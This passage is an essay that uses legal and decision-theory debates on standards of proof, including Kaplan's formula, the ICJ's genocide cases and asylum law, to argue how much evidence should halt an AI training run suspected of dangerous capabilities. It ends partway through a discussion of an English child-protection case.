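# How much proof should halt an AI training run when missing a danger would be catastrophic?

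## What does it mean to set a standard of proof by the costs of error?

AI developers train a large model by having computers adjust billions of numerical settings, called weights, for weeks or months until the model does well at its training tasks. Training may also give the model abilities that could do great harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks without help. One proposed safeguard is a halt trigger, a rule that training must stop if an evaluator officially concludes that the model meets a stated condition, such as having one of these abilities. That conclusion is called the trigger finding.

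Such rules apply to training as well as public release because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. In reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts at a task, the unfinished model may already be running code and operating software. Employees also use unreleased models on the company's own systems. A thief who copies the weights gets the model's capabilities even if the developer never planned to sell it.

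Evaluators cannot reliably read a capability off the weights, so they infer it from tests, and tests mislead. A model may fail a task that it could do with better instructions, or succeed because the task was easier than the real thing. A decision about a trigger finding therefore has four possible outcomes:

| | The model has the dangerous capability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Training halts | Right halt | Needless halt (false positive) |
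| Training continues | Missed capability (false negative) | Right continuation |

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before an evaluator finds that a model has a dangerous capability. If the tests stay the same, a higher standard leads to fewer needless halts but more missed capabilities. Only better evidence reduces both errors. Lawyers have argued about how to set a standard of proof since long before AI existed.

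### Standards and burdens in law

Anglo-American courts use three main standards of proof. In most civil disputes, the plaintiff must prove the claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* entry puts at a probability above 50%. Some weightier civil matters, such as confining a person to a hospital, require "clear and convincing evidence", perhaps 75 to 80%. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, for which *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) gives a usual range of 90 to 99%. The same events can lead to different verdicts under different standards. In 1995 a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, and the victim's family later won a civil suit against him over the killing.

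The percentages are scholars' interpretations. Courts mostly refuse to give any, and one American court warned that attempts to define reasonable doubt only "muddy the water". Without a number, people have to interpret the phrase themselves. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite studies in which laypeople and lawyers understood it in wildly different ways, so two defendants facing nearly the same evidence can get opposite verdicts. A halt trigger that required "credible evidence" of danger would create the same problem, since each evaluator would have to decide privately how probable the danger must be.

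The burden of proof, which is separate from the standard, determines which side loses if the evidence falls short of that standard. The prosecution carries the burden in a criminal trial, so a jury that remains in real doubt must acquit. If a capability test is inconclusive, training continues when the evaluator has to show danger and stops when the developer has to show safety. In principle, a drafter can convert one kind of rule into the other, because halting at a 1% probability of danger amounts to requiring the developer to establish safety with more than 99% probability. But the burden still matters when evidence is missing, perhaps because nobody ran the test or the developer withheld the logs, since a probability threshold does not determine which side loses in that case.

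### From costs to a threshold

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, provides a way to derive the standard of proof instead of picking it by feel. The method compares the expected loss of each choice, which is the loss if that choice is wrong multiplied by the probability that it is wrong.

Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the model has the dangerous capability. Write C(needless) for the cost of a needless halt and C(miss) for the cost of a missed capability. An evaluator who halts training goes wrong only if the model is harmless, so the expected loss from halting is (1 − p) × C(needless). An evaluator who lets training continue goes wrong only if the model is dangerous, so the expected loss from continuing is p × C(miss). Halting is the cheaper choice when

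p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(needless).

Adding p × C(needless) to both sides gives

p × (C(miss) + C(needless)) > C(needless),

and dividing by the sum in the brackets leaves p alone on the left. The evaluator should halt when p exceeds

p* = C(needless) / (C(needless) + C(miss)).

This p* is the decision threshold. It depends only on the error-cost ratio, r = C(miss) / C(needless), since the formula simplifies to p* = 1 / (1 + r). Setting the threshold therefore requires only a judgment of how many needless halts would be as bad as one missed capability, not a dollar value for either error.

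If the two errors are equally bad, r is 1 and the threshold is 50%, which is the ordinary civil standard. For criminal trials, the traditional starting point is the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone's remark that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If we take this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for convicting is 10 / (10 + 1), or about 91%. If instead a missed danger is ten times worse than a needless intervention, the threshold for intervening is about 9%. If a missed capability is 99 times worse than a needless halt, the threshold for halting is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

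We can check that last figure by comparing expected losses. Suppose a needless halt carries a loss of 1 unit, a missed danger carries a loss of 99, and the evidence puts the probability of danger at 5%. Halting has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, and continuing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95. The evaluator should therefore halt, even though the model will be harmless in nineteen such cases out of twenty. At a probability of 0.5%, the expected losses are 0.995 for halting and 0.495 for continuing, so training should go on. People don't ordinarily call a 5% probability "proof", but the formula justifies a halt whenever continuing has the higher expected loss, even if the evaluator doesn't believe the model is dangerous.

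The arithmetic holds only if the halt prevents the harm and p reflects both the test result and how likely the danger was before the test. A halt that works only some of the time needs a higher threshold.

### Kaplan's method and Tribe's objection

The American legal scholar John Kaplan introduced this reasoning to law in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Alan Cullison independently developed much the same approach at about the same time. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, Kaplan starts from the idea that a juror who wants the truth can still make two kinds of error, and may mind one more than the other. His rule, which is the formula above with different labels, is to convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the disutility, or badness, of acquitting a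 guilty person and Di is that of convicting an innocent one.

Within two years, Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court cited Kaplan in a concurring opinion in *In re Winship* (1970), the case that made proof beyond a reasonable doubt a constitutional requirement. Harlan wrote that the choice of standard should "reflect an assessment of the comparative social disutility" of the two errors (quoted in DeKay (1996), *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*).

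The best-known attack came a year later in Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), and it is partly moral. A jury that convicts at an announced probability of 95% is telling the accused that it would rather accept a one-in-twenty risk of punishing an innocent person than ask for more proof. Every legal system operates with the knowledge that some of its verdicts will be wrong, but Tribe thinks instructing juries to aim at a rate of error is very different. He also worries that jurors given a formula would come to see their own role as mechanical.

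Tribe also finds faults in the model itself. One example in the article yields a threshold of 4/7, about 57%. Tribe argues that it is worse to convict an innocent person whose guilt seemed just over 57% likely than one whose guilt seemed certain. If so, the cost of the error depends on the probability, and there may be no single threshold. A juror who hopes that the accused is guilty may let that hope affect both how they read the evidence and which standard they choose. The model also leaves out facts that anyone designing a trial system would want, such as how many innocent people come to trial or how far convictions deter crime.

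DeKay answers the technical complaint by keeping Tribe's supposition that the costs vary linearly with the probability of guilt and adding that each error is worst when the evidence pointed most strongly against it. Only one threshold then remains between 0 and 1, because acquitting is clearly better at zero probability, convicting is clearly better at certainty, and the quadratic curve for the difference between them can cross zero only once in between. The usual reply to the worry about mechanical jurors, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that thresholds can vary with the stakes, and that the numbers can guide the people who design a standard even if no juror ever sees them.

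Jellema's article is about preventive sanctions, such as detaining people whom a court judges likely to commit violence. It argues that the objection is much weaker for these sanctions, because predictions of danger are inherently probabilistic and the purpose is to prevent harm, not to give anyone what they deserve. This reply fits halt triggers better, since a halt is also preventive and a training run has no dignity to violate.

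One part of Tribe's critique still applies to AI, and it is the most useful part for someone drafting a standard. Tribe expected that if anyone used such a model, it would be lawmakers setting standards for the whole system rather than the person deciding a case. The Supreme Court later took a similar position in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), holding that a standard of proof "necessarily must be calibrated in advance". An evaluator who weighs the costs of error only after seeing the test result, when the decision could halt an expensive run, would be strongly tempted to raise the estimated cost of a needless halt.

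### Why scholars disagree about the values

Kaplan's formula counts only the errors. The philosopher Larry Laudan and a co-author, Harry Saunders, argued in 2009 that right decisions have values too, and that leaving them out can badly distort the threshold. A formula with all four outcomes, writing U for the value of each, is

p* = [U(right continuation) − U(needless halt)] / {[U(right halt) − U(missed capability)] + [U(right continuation) − U(needless halt)]}.

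Jellema works through an example of this effect from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who gives a correct acquittal the value 0, a correct conviction 1, a wrongful acquittal −1 and a wrongful conviction −10. These values keep Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio, but the threshold is 10 / (2 + 10), or 83%, rather than the 91% from Kaplan's formula. Laudan and Saunders collected several proposals that kept the ten-to-one ratio and made reasonable assumptions about right verdicts. The resulting thresholds ranged from 55% to 95%, and they thought that some plausible values would bring the criminal standard below 50%.

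The spread arises because values of this sort have no natural zero, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Subtracting 10 from each of Lillquist's four numbers leaves every comparison between outcomes unchanged, along with the 83% threshold. But it moves the two errors from −1 and −10 to −11 and −20, a ratio of less than two to one. A ratio between errors therefore means little unless we state which outcome each error is being compared with.

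The problem is easy to fix for a halt trigger. The short formula is exact if the cost of a needless halt is defined as how much worse it is than letting the same harmless model continue, and the cost of a missed capability as how much worse it is than halting the same dangerous model. Suppose a halt costs 1 unit whether or not the model is dangerous, and a dangerous model left running would do 100 units of harm. A miss then costs 99 units, because halting the dangerous model would have cost 1, so the threshold is 1%.

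Agreeing on the numbers is harder. Jellema describes a study of how psychiatrists and former mental patients judged the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. Under Kaplan's formula, the patients' answer implies a threshold above 99% and the psychiatrists' answer implies one of 12.5%. Each group gave more weight to the error it was more likely to suffer from. AI developers, who pay for needless halts, and the public, who would be exposed to a dangerous capability that was missed, are unlikely to agree more closely.

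To narrow such gaps, Laudan and Saunders suggested asking judges and jurors how much they would pay to turn a wrongful acquittal into a correct conviction, and a wrongful conviction into a correct acquittal. These questions at least measure the differences that determine the threshold. Jellema doubts that any survey will find a consensus and proposes instead assigning values, computing the threshold, asking whether it is reasonable, and revising the values if it is not.

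Jellema tests this method on an imaginary law allowing repeat violent offenders to be detained for up to two years. Jellema first treats a missed danger as ten times worse than a needless detention, which gives a threshold of roughly 10%. Finding that far too low, Jellema revises the ratio to ten to seven and arrives at about 52%. Revising the ratio this way risks choosing the threshold first and then setting the costs of error to match. Jellema does have independent reasons for the change, since most violent offences are not murders and two years is a long time to lock up a harmless person. Someone who objects to a 1% halt threshold would likewise need reasons based on how bad a miss or a halt would really be, rather than on discomfort with the percentage.

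### The threshold does not fix the ratio of errors

Blackstone's maxim can also be read as a claim about how many errors of each kind a good system should produce, with ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. DeKay showed that a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of errors, including more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals, depending on the base rate (the share of defendants who are guilty) and on how well the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent. Many writers have wrongly assumed that this threshold produces the ten-to-one ratio.

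Suppose there are 1,000 trials, and the evidence in each is either strong or weak. By chance, 10% of innocent defendants face strong evidence. Among guilty defendants, 60% face it where police work is poor and 99% where it is excellent. Juries know these rates, calculate the probability of guilt correctly, and convict only if it is at least 91%. Weak evidence is never enough to convict.

| Defendants | Guilty who face strong evidence | Probability of guilt given strong evidence | Wrongful acquittals | Wrongful convictions |
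|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 guilty, 100 innocent | 60% | 98% | 360 | 10 |
| 900 guilty, 100 innocent | 99% | 99% | 9 | 10 |
| 600 guilty, 400 innocent | 60% | 90% | 600 | 0 |
| 600 guilty, 400 innocent | 99% | 94% | 6 | 40 |

The threshold is the same in every row, but the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions ranges from 36 to 1 down to about 1 to 7. With 600 guilty defendants and poor police work, strong evidence raises the probability of guilt only to 90%, just short of the threshold, so the juries acquit everybody. This is still the policy with the lowest total cost of error. If a wrongful conviction counts as 10 units and a wrongful acquittal as 1, acquitting everyone adds up to 600 units. Convicting on strong evidence would add up to 640, with 400 for the 40 innocent people convicted and 240 for the guilty people acquitted. The threshold keeps the total cost of error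 as low as the evidence permits, but it isn't meant to produce errors in a chosen ratio. DeKay blames the wish for such a ratio, not the use of thresholds.

A target ratio would be hard to enforce anyway, because nobody can count the errors. To estimate the number of wrongful acquittals in *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent*, Laudan (2015) had to assume that about half of those acquitted at trial were guilty, or some 7,500 people. Laudan suspected that the true figure was higher.

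The same correction applies to a halt trigger with a 1% threshold. If the evaluators' probabilities are accurate, the threshold keeps the expected share of dangerous models among the runs that continue at or below 1%. Up to 99% of the halted runs could be harmless, but the threshold does not commit anyone to 99 needless halts for each missed capability. The number of halts depends on how common the capability is and how good the tests are. If a test separates dangerous models from harmless ones well, evaluators might seldom halt a harmless model. If even a clean result leaves the probability of danger at 2%, they would have to halt every run they examined.

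## Do graver stakes call for more proof or for less?

A halt agreement between countries would be a treaty, and treaty lawyers look to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. The Court requires more certainty for graver accusations. However, the worse it would be to miss a capability, the lower the probability of danger that can justify a halt. Both positions sound sensible, but a drafter who combined them would be telling evaluators to wait for more evidence and to act on less.

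### What the International Court of Justice requires

The principle goes back to the Court's first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). Mines in Albanian waters had killed more than forty British sailors, and one of Britain's arguments was that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's connivance. The Court answered that such a grave charge against a state would need "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". In *Oil Platforms* (2003), a dispute over American attacks on Iranian installations, Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in a separate opinion that parties still could not tell what standard they had to meet. She found only general agreement that graver charges need more confidence in the evidence. The *Bosnian Genocide* judgment (2007) was more definite. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence and said it had to be "fully convinced", as Just Security's *Proving Genocide Patterns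 of Conduct* recounts. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish genocide, but not for committing it. None of these three passages explains why a graver charge should need stronger proof.

For years almost no evidence met this standard. According to Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, the evidence in the Bosnian case met it only for the Srebrenica massacre, and the evidence in a later case between Croatia and Serbia did not meet it at all. Then, on 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention in its treatment of the Rohingya minority. This was the first time the Court had condemned a state for genocide, AFP reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026).

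The Court reached that result without openly lowering the standard of proof. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), a two-part commentary on EJIL: Talk!, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic explains that the judges again required fully conclusive evidence and tied the level of certainty to the seriousness of the allegation, even though their colleague Judge Charlesworth had invited them to reconsider. He considers the standard indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

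The judges did change how they weighed the evidence. They split nine to six on genocidal intent, and a joint dissent accused the majority of keeping the old standard in form while undermining it in practice. EJIL: Talk! finds some truth in the accusation, though Milanovic thinks the majority's approach was legitimate on the whole. The judgment devotes one paragraph to the standard of proof and forty-nine to the weight of the evidence. A halt treaty that borrowed the phrase "fully conclusive" would leave its evaluators the same room to disagree.

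### Gravity of the charge and gravity of a miss

The Court's principle concerns how serious it is to hold a state or person responsible, while the case for a low halt threshold rests on how much harm follows if nobody finds a real danger. In a genocide trial, the judges mostly look back at killings that no verdict can undo. An evaluator testing an unfinished model is trying to prevent something that has not happened yet, so missing a danger matters much more.

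Lawyers could defend the Court's principle by arguing that a false finding injures the accused, that grave wrongs are rare, or that the court's own authority is at risk. These reasons carry quite different weight when the question is whether to halt a training run.

Most obviously, a graver charge increases the harm done by a wrongful finding. A false finding of genocide stigmatizes a state for generations and may oblige it to pay reparations, while a false finding that it exceeded a fishing quota does neither. In the formula, this greater harm raises the threshold of proof if the harm from missing a real violation stays the same.

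For a halt trigger, the size of this injury depends on the wording. If the evaluator has to conclude that a government "violated the agreement by developing a prohibited weapon", a false finding would do much the same damage as one in The Hague. If the evaluator only has to conclude that "this model meets condition 3", they accuse nobody, because the same sentence would be equally true of a developer that had followed every rule. The developer still loses time and money, but the halt causes those losses, and they do not grow with the danger of the suspected capability.

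Newspapers and rival companies might still read blame into a no-fault finding. Drafters can limit the damage by using one procedure to decide whether the run stops and another to decide whether anyone hid test results or lied to inspectors. The second procedure can keep a high standard of proof and take years without delaying the halt.

### Rarity belongs in the prior probability

Grave wrongs may often be rare, but that is not a reason to require a higher standard of proof for them. Rarity should affect the probability of danger that the evaluator calculates, not the threshold with which the evaluator compares it. In *Criminal Proof*, the philosopher Lewis Ross (2023) mentions that the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria did link the standard for proving a crime to how common the crime is.

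Suppose one model in a thousand of some kind has a dangerous capability. That is the prior probability, the chance of danger before the test result comes in. The test then gives a result that is fifty times more probable if the capability is present than if it is absent, so the likelihood ratio is 50. The odds of danger start at 1 to 999, and the result multiplies them by 50:

(1 / 999) × 50 = 50 / 999, or a probability of about 4.8%.

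If one model in ten had the capability, the odds would start at 1 to 9 and rise to 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%. The same test result leaves the rarer danger much less likely. The starting odds already account fully for rarity, so the threshold doesn't need to change because of it.

An evaluator who raised the threshold from 1% to 10% "because such capabilities are rare" would count that rarity twice, since the estimated probability of danger already reflects it. Training would then continue on the model with a 4.8% probability of danger, even though that is well over the 1% threshold that the consequences of error justified. English judges in child-protection cases took years to clear up the same confusion between how unlikely an allegation is and how much proof it needs.

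The premise is also weaker for AI than for genocide. Most governments do not commit genocide, so an accusation against one of them starts out unlikely to be true. But the severity of a dangerous capability is not much of a guide to how common it is among models. If a developer's previous model almost met the condition for a halt, a larger successor may well meet it, however terrible the capability. The prior should come from such evidence, including earlier models' results and the data and computing power used to train the new one.

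### The authority of whoever makes the finding

The International Court of Justice has no police force, so it depends on states accepting its judgments. A genocide finding that later proved false would damage it badly. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), published six months before the Myanmar judgment, describes the Court's evidence rules as designed to keep genocide findings rare.

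If an evaluator halted ten training runs and later tests cleared all ten models, governments might stop listening to it. But those results would not show that the evaluator had done its job badly. If the evidence had given each model a 5% probability of being dangerous, there would be about a 60% chance that all ten were harmless. The evaluator could defend itself by publishing its probability estimate at the time of each halt. Outsiders could then check, over many cases, whether roughly one in twenty of the models given a 5% probability proved dangerous.

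Governments may be less patient, and an evaluator that halts runs needlessly can lose authority with them. But it also loses authority when it misses a dangerous capability. An evaluator that cleared a model shortly before someone used it to start an epidemic would probably lose more trust than one that stopped ten harmless runs. Concern for authority is therefore a reason to avoid both errors, and a drafter cannot assume that it is a stronger reason to avoid needless halts.

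### If both errors get worse, the threshold stays put

Lawyers often justify the high criminal standard by the high stakes of a criminal trial. The Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well. If we multiply the weights on both sides of a balance by the same number, it still tips the same way. In the formula for the threshold, multiplying both costs by a factor k gives

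p* = k × C(needless) / (k × C(needless) + k × C(miss)),

and k cancels. Gravity changes the threshold only if it changes the error-cost ratio.

| Change in the stakes | Cost of a needless halt | Cost of a missed capability | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Both errors become 1,000 times worse | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Only a miss becomes 10 times worse | 1 | 100 | 1% |
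| Only a needless halt becomes 10 times worse | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The enormous stakes of AI don't by themselves justify either a low or a high threshold of proof. Anyone who cites them also has to say which error has become worse, missing a danger or halting a safe run, and by how much relative to the other.

Kaplow illustrates the point by applying courtroom maxims to medicine. Doctors ask how likely a patient is to have a disease, what the treatment would do for a patient who has it, and what it would do to one who does not. No sensible doctor would decide on chemotherapy by asking only whether the patient is more likely than not to have cancer, or adopt a general rule that it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy person. Kaplow regards the comparison as fairly close for legal rules that regulate future conduct, and less close for rules that work by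 deterring people beforehand. A halt trigger mainly regulates future conduct, although developers would also adapt to it in advance.

The common-factor argument also explains why criminal law is a misleading guide here. Worse crimes carry longer sentences, so as a crime becomes graver, convicting an innocent person becomes worse, and so does acquitting a guilty one. The ratio between those two harms might therefore not change much. But stopping a particular training run for a month does roughly the same harm whether the evaluator suspects that the model could help make a biological weapon or only that it could write convincing scam emails. A graver suspected capability therefore increases only the harm of missing a real danger, which lowers the threshold of proof for a halt.

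This holds for a given run, but a larger run usually costs more to halt, so drafters cannot assume that the ratio keeps rising as models grow.

### Less proof for serial offenders and terrorists?

Scholars of criminal law have fought over the same inference. Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, used Kaplan's formula to argue for a lower standard of proof when the accused is a serial offender. Laudan estimates that a guilty serial offender who goes free commits about 1.2 further serious crimes during the three years that a typical prison term would have lasted. A guilty first-time offender commits about a third as many, or 0.4. Laudan counts a wrongful conviction as 2.2 harms in either case: one to the innocent prisoner and 1.2 that the real culprit goes on to commit. The thresholds are then

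- for serial offenders, 2.2 / (2.2 + 1.2), or about 65%;
- for first-time offenders, 2.2 / (2.2 + 0.4), or about 85%.

Laudan would keep proof beyond a reasonable doubt for first-time offenders and use "clear and convincing evidence" for repeat offenders. He accepts the Supreme Court's view in *Winship* that convicting an innocent person is a worse error than acquitting a guilty one, but argues that any standard of proof well above 50% is consistent with that view.

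The figures depend on disputable assumptions. Ross notes that the philosopher Georgi Gardiner has forcefully criticised Laudan's reading of the crime statistics. The calculation also treats a wrongful prison term as no worse than a single violent crime. If it were as bad as five such crimes, the threshold for serial offenders would rise to 84%. Laudan defends treating serial offenders differently because they already get longer sentences, but longer sentences also make wrongful convictions worse, and the fixed figure of 2.2 doesn't account for that. These objections apply to the estimates of harm and don't refute the inference that the threshold should fall if acquitting the guilty becomes more harmful and convicting the innocent does not.

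Terrorism is a harder case for the usual view. Ross describes an argument from Lillquist, who opens an article by remarking that letting ten guilty men go free is dangerous in an age of suicide bombers with access to bioweapons. Every legal system has a maximum penalty, so a person who kills a few people may get the same sentence as one who blows up Times Square. Once the maximum applies, a graver crime increases the harm from releasing a guilty person but not the sentence an innocent person might suffer. The two no longer grow by a common factor, so the formula calls for less proof. The same reasoning applies to a halt at any level of danger, because what a developer loses by halting doesn't depend on how dangerous the capability is.

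Ross sets out these arguments in order to reject them. If consequences alone set the standard of proof, a court might convict people of terrorism, rape or murder on weaker evidence than it needs for petty theft, and perhaps on evidence that leaves guilt less likely than not. Ross finds this unpalatable and infers that the standard of proof for criminal guilt cannot rest on consequences alone. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (2015), the philosopher of law Alec Walen starts from the same problem and argues that when the threshold falls far enough, punishment becomes a "fig leaf" for locking up people whom the state considers dangerous.

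### Which objections depend on punishing a person?

Ross argues instead that a guilty verdict licenses the community to blame someone, and that blame requires belief, not just a high probability. If a babysitter reports that one of two children drew on the wall, the parents do not give each child half the blame. If 75% of a concert audience got in without paying, nobody may blame a randomly chosen listener on that statistic alone. A verdict should also settle the matter, so that the public can stop asking whether the convicted person did it. Ross concludes that a conviction in any criminal trial requires at least enough evidence for a rational observer to believe that the accused is guilty.

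Ross allows the standard of proof to rise above that minimum when punishments are harsher, because they make wrongful convictions worse. But in Ross's view, the harm of letting guilty people go never lowers the standard. Ross cites a study by Bindler and Hjalmarsson of more than 200,000 historical cases, in which conviction rates for the same crimes rose markedly after the death penalty and transportation to penal colonies were abolished. This suggests that juries had wanted stronger proof when the penalty was severe, although Ross warns that other interpretations are possible.

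Very little of this applies to a halt whose wording assigns no fault. An evaluator who stops a run at a 5% probability of danger is not blaming anyone and doesn't have to believe that the model is dangerous. The halt also usually opens an inquiry rather than settling the question, since one reason to stop training is to run better tests before the model changes further. Ross's minimum would apply if the agreement treated the finding that triggers a halt as a verdict on the developer.

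Walen's defence of the high standard depends even more directly on punishment. On Walen's retributive view, people who commit serious wrongs deserve punishment, and everyone else has a right not to be punished. Deterring crime and keeping dangerous people off the streets are good reasons to punish, but however great these benefits are, they count only after the state has established that the person deserves punishment. Walen applies the same restriction to setting the standard of proof. The state may weigh the value of giving a guilty person what they deserve against the harm of punishing an innocent one, but it may not consider the future crimes that a conviction would prevent. Walen concludes that the standard should be high, though not as high as possible.

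A training run cannot deserve anything, so the harm that a halt would prevent counts from the beginning. In a footnote, Walen similarly treats preventive detention as a separate question from punishment. Walen also quotes a remark attributed to Otto von Bismarck, that it is better for ten innocent men to suffer than for one guilty man to escape. This is an appalling rule for prisons. Applied to training runs, with needless halts in place of suffering innocent men, it would mean halting whenever the probability of danger exceeded about 9%, which many people would find too lax for a model that might help start a pandemic.

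Ross's claim that a more burdensome mistake calls for more confidence also applies to halting a training run. A halt that would bankrupt a developer needs more evidence than one that would delay it by a week, because halting needlessly would do more harm. But the formula already includes that harm, and it also includes the harm of missing a danger, which Ross leaves out to protect the accused.

One of Ross's examples helps to resolve the conflict between the Court's principle and the low threshold. A cook should be more confident that a meal contains no nuts before serving it to a guest with a fatal allergy than before serving it to anyone else. The graver stakes call for more proof that the meal is safe, so the cook should throw it away on weaker evidence of nuts. The same principle can therefore require more proof of one claim and less proof of the opposite claim. The claim that needs more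 proof is the one that would do grave harm if wrongly accepted. In a genocide case, that claim is that the state is guilty, and in a training run where missing a danger would be catastrophic, it is that the model is safe to keep training.

Someone might still argue that a government must be more careful about harm it inflicts than about harm it fails to prevent. The government itself harms a developer it wrongly halts, while someone else harms the victims of a capability it misses. Walen rejects this distinction as a basis for the criminal standard, but many people find it persuasive, and it does not depend on punishment or blame. Suppose a missed capability is 99 times as bad as a needless halt, but we count the halt ten times over because the government causes it. The threshold for halting then rises from 1% to 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9%, which is still far below even the ordinary civil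 standard.

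## Where have courts and regulators accepted weaker proof because a miss would be grave?

Courts and regulators sometimes act on probabilities well below 50% when waiting for proof could be disastrous. They seldom calculate a threshold, so we have to look at each rule and the stated reasons for it to see whether the standard is low because a miss would be grave.

### Orders before a final judgment

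The International Court of Justice can order a state to act long before it decides whether that state has broken the law. These orders, called provisional measures, bind the state until the Court's final judgment. In January 2020, about ten weeks after The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, the judges unanimously ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, restrain its army, preserve evidence and report regularly on its compliance.

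A state that asks the International Court of Justice for provisional measures must show that the rights it wants to protect are plausible and face a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice, meaning damage that no later judgment could repair. It doesn't have to prove a violation. Myanmar argued that an accusation as grave as genocide required the judges to look for genocidal intent even at this early stage. The judges disagreed because provisional measures exist to protect both sides' rights while the case continues, so the gravity of the charge did not raise the standard as it does for a final judgment.

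If the judges wrongly refused the order, more people might die before the final judgment, whereas if they wrongly granted it, Myanmar would only have to write some reports and obey a treaty that already bound it. The light burden of a needless order therefore supports the low standard of proof as much as the gravity of a miss does.

Even so, the public can easily mistake such an order for a verdict. After the Court ordered provisional measures against Israel in January 2024, many news outlets reported that it had found the claim of genocide plausible. Joan Donoghue, the Court's president at the time, later corrected this in a BBC interview. The judges had found that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, which is a much weaker conclusion.

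The Genocide Convention also obliges states to prevent genocide, and the Court has set a low threshold for when they must act. Its 2007 judgment in the Bosnian case held that the duty begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will occur. The Court thought it would be absurd for the duty to begin only once the killing had started. Once the duty begins, a state must use whatever means it reasonably has, though it does not have to succeed. Serbia could therefore be responsible for failing to prevent genocide even though the evidence did not show that it had committed it.

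The Court never said how probable a "serious" risk must be. It also required a high level of certainty that Serbia had breached the duty, so the low standard applied only to the danger. Separate procedures for halting a run and penalizing a developer could likewise require less proof for the halt than for the penalty.

### Sending people back to danger

The best-known number comes from refugee law. *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1987, involved a Nicaraguan woman who had overstayed her visa and asked for asylum. Her brother had been tortured and imprisoned for his politics, and she feared the same if she went home. An immigration judge turned her down because she hadn't shown a "clear probability" of persecution, which in practice meant a chance of more than 50%.

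The Supreme Court held that asylum applicants need not show that they would probably be persecuted. The law offered asylum to people with a "well-founded fear" of persecution, and a person can have good reason to fear something that will probably not happen. The Court borrowed a refugee law scholar's example of a country where the government kills every tenth man or sends him to a remote labor camp. Anyone who escaped would have a well-founded fear of returning, so a 10% chance of persecution can be enough.

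By the formula, a 10% threshold is right if sending a refugee back to persecution is nine times as bad as needlessly granting asylum. The judges relied on the words Congress had chosen and on the United Nations refugee treaty that Congress wanted to follow, without comparing the two errors. The case shows that a legal system can work with a 10% threshold, but it doesn't show that judges derive thresholds from how bad each error would be.

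American law applied two thresholds to the same danger. Cardoza-Fonseca could also ask for "withholding of deportation", which stopped the government from sending her to Nicaragua in particular. To get it, she had to show that persecution was more likely than not. If the gravity of a miss alone set the standard, the two tests would be the same, because the persecution would be equally grave in both.

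The government argued that it made no sense for asylum to have the easier test when it brings greater benefits than withholding. The Court answered that passing the asylum test only makes a person eligible, and the Attorney General may still refuse, whereas withholding is compulsory once the applicant passes the test. A trigger that halts training automatically is more like withholding, and one that lets officials decide whether to halt is more like asylum. On the American approach, a drafter could more easily defend a lower threshold for a trigger that leaves the decision to officials.

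Under European human rights law, a low threshold of proof is enough to bar a government from sending someone to another country. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), a man facing a murder trial in Virginia argued that Britain should not extradite him because he might spend years on death row there. The European Court of Human Rights held that a government may not send someone away if there are substantial grounds for believing that they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. The court does not normally rule on violations that have yet to happen, but it made an exception because of the "serious and irreparable nature" of the suffering at stake.

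However, the European court considers only one of the two errors. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), the British government proposed that a deportee who threatens national security should have to show that ill-treatment is more likely than not. Under the formula, the threshold should rise because needlessly letting a dangerous person stay does more harm. The court rejected the proposal because the ban on torture is absolute, and the danger a person poses does not make them less likely to suffer torture. Applying this precedent to AI would require arguing that no commercial or scientific loss could justify accepting a real risk of catastrophe. Arguing for a low threshold by weighing the harm from both errors does not require that claim, because it allows training to continue when the danger is small enough.

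### Children at risk

English judges have argued openly about this problem. Under the Children Act 1989, a court can place a child in care if the child "is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm". The court risks breaking up a family needlessly if it makes the order and leaving a child with an abuser if it refuses.

*In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1995), usually called Re H, concerned a mother with four daughters. One of the older girls said that the mother's partner had sexually abused her, and the local council wanted to protect the younger ones. The trial judge suspected the man but could not find the abuse proved. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether suspicion was enough to show that the younger girls were likely to suffer harm.

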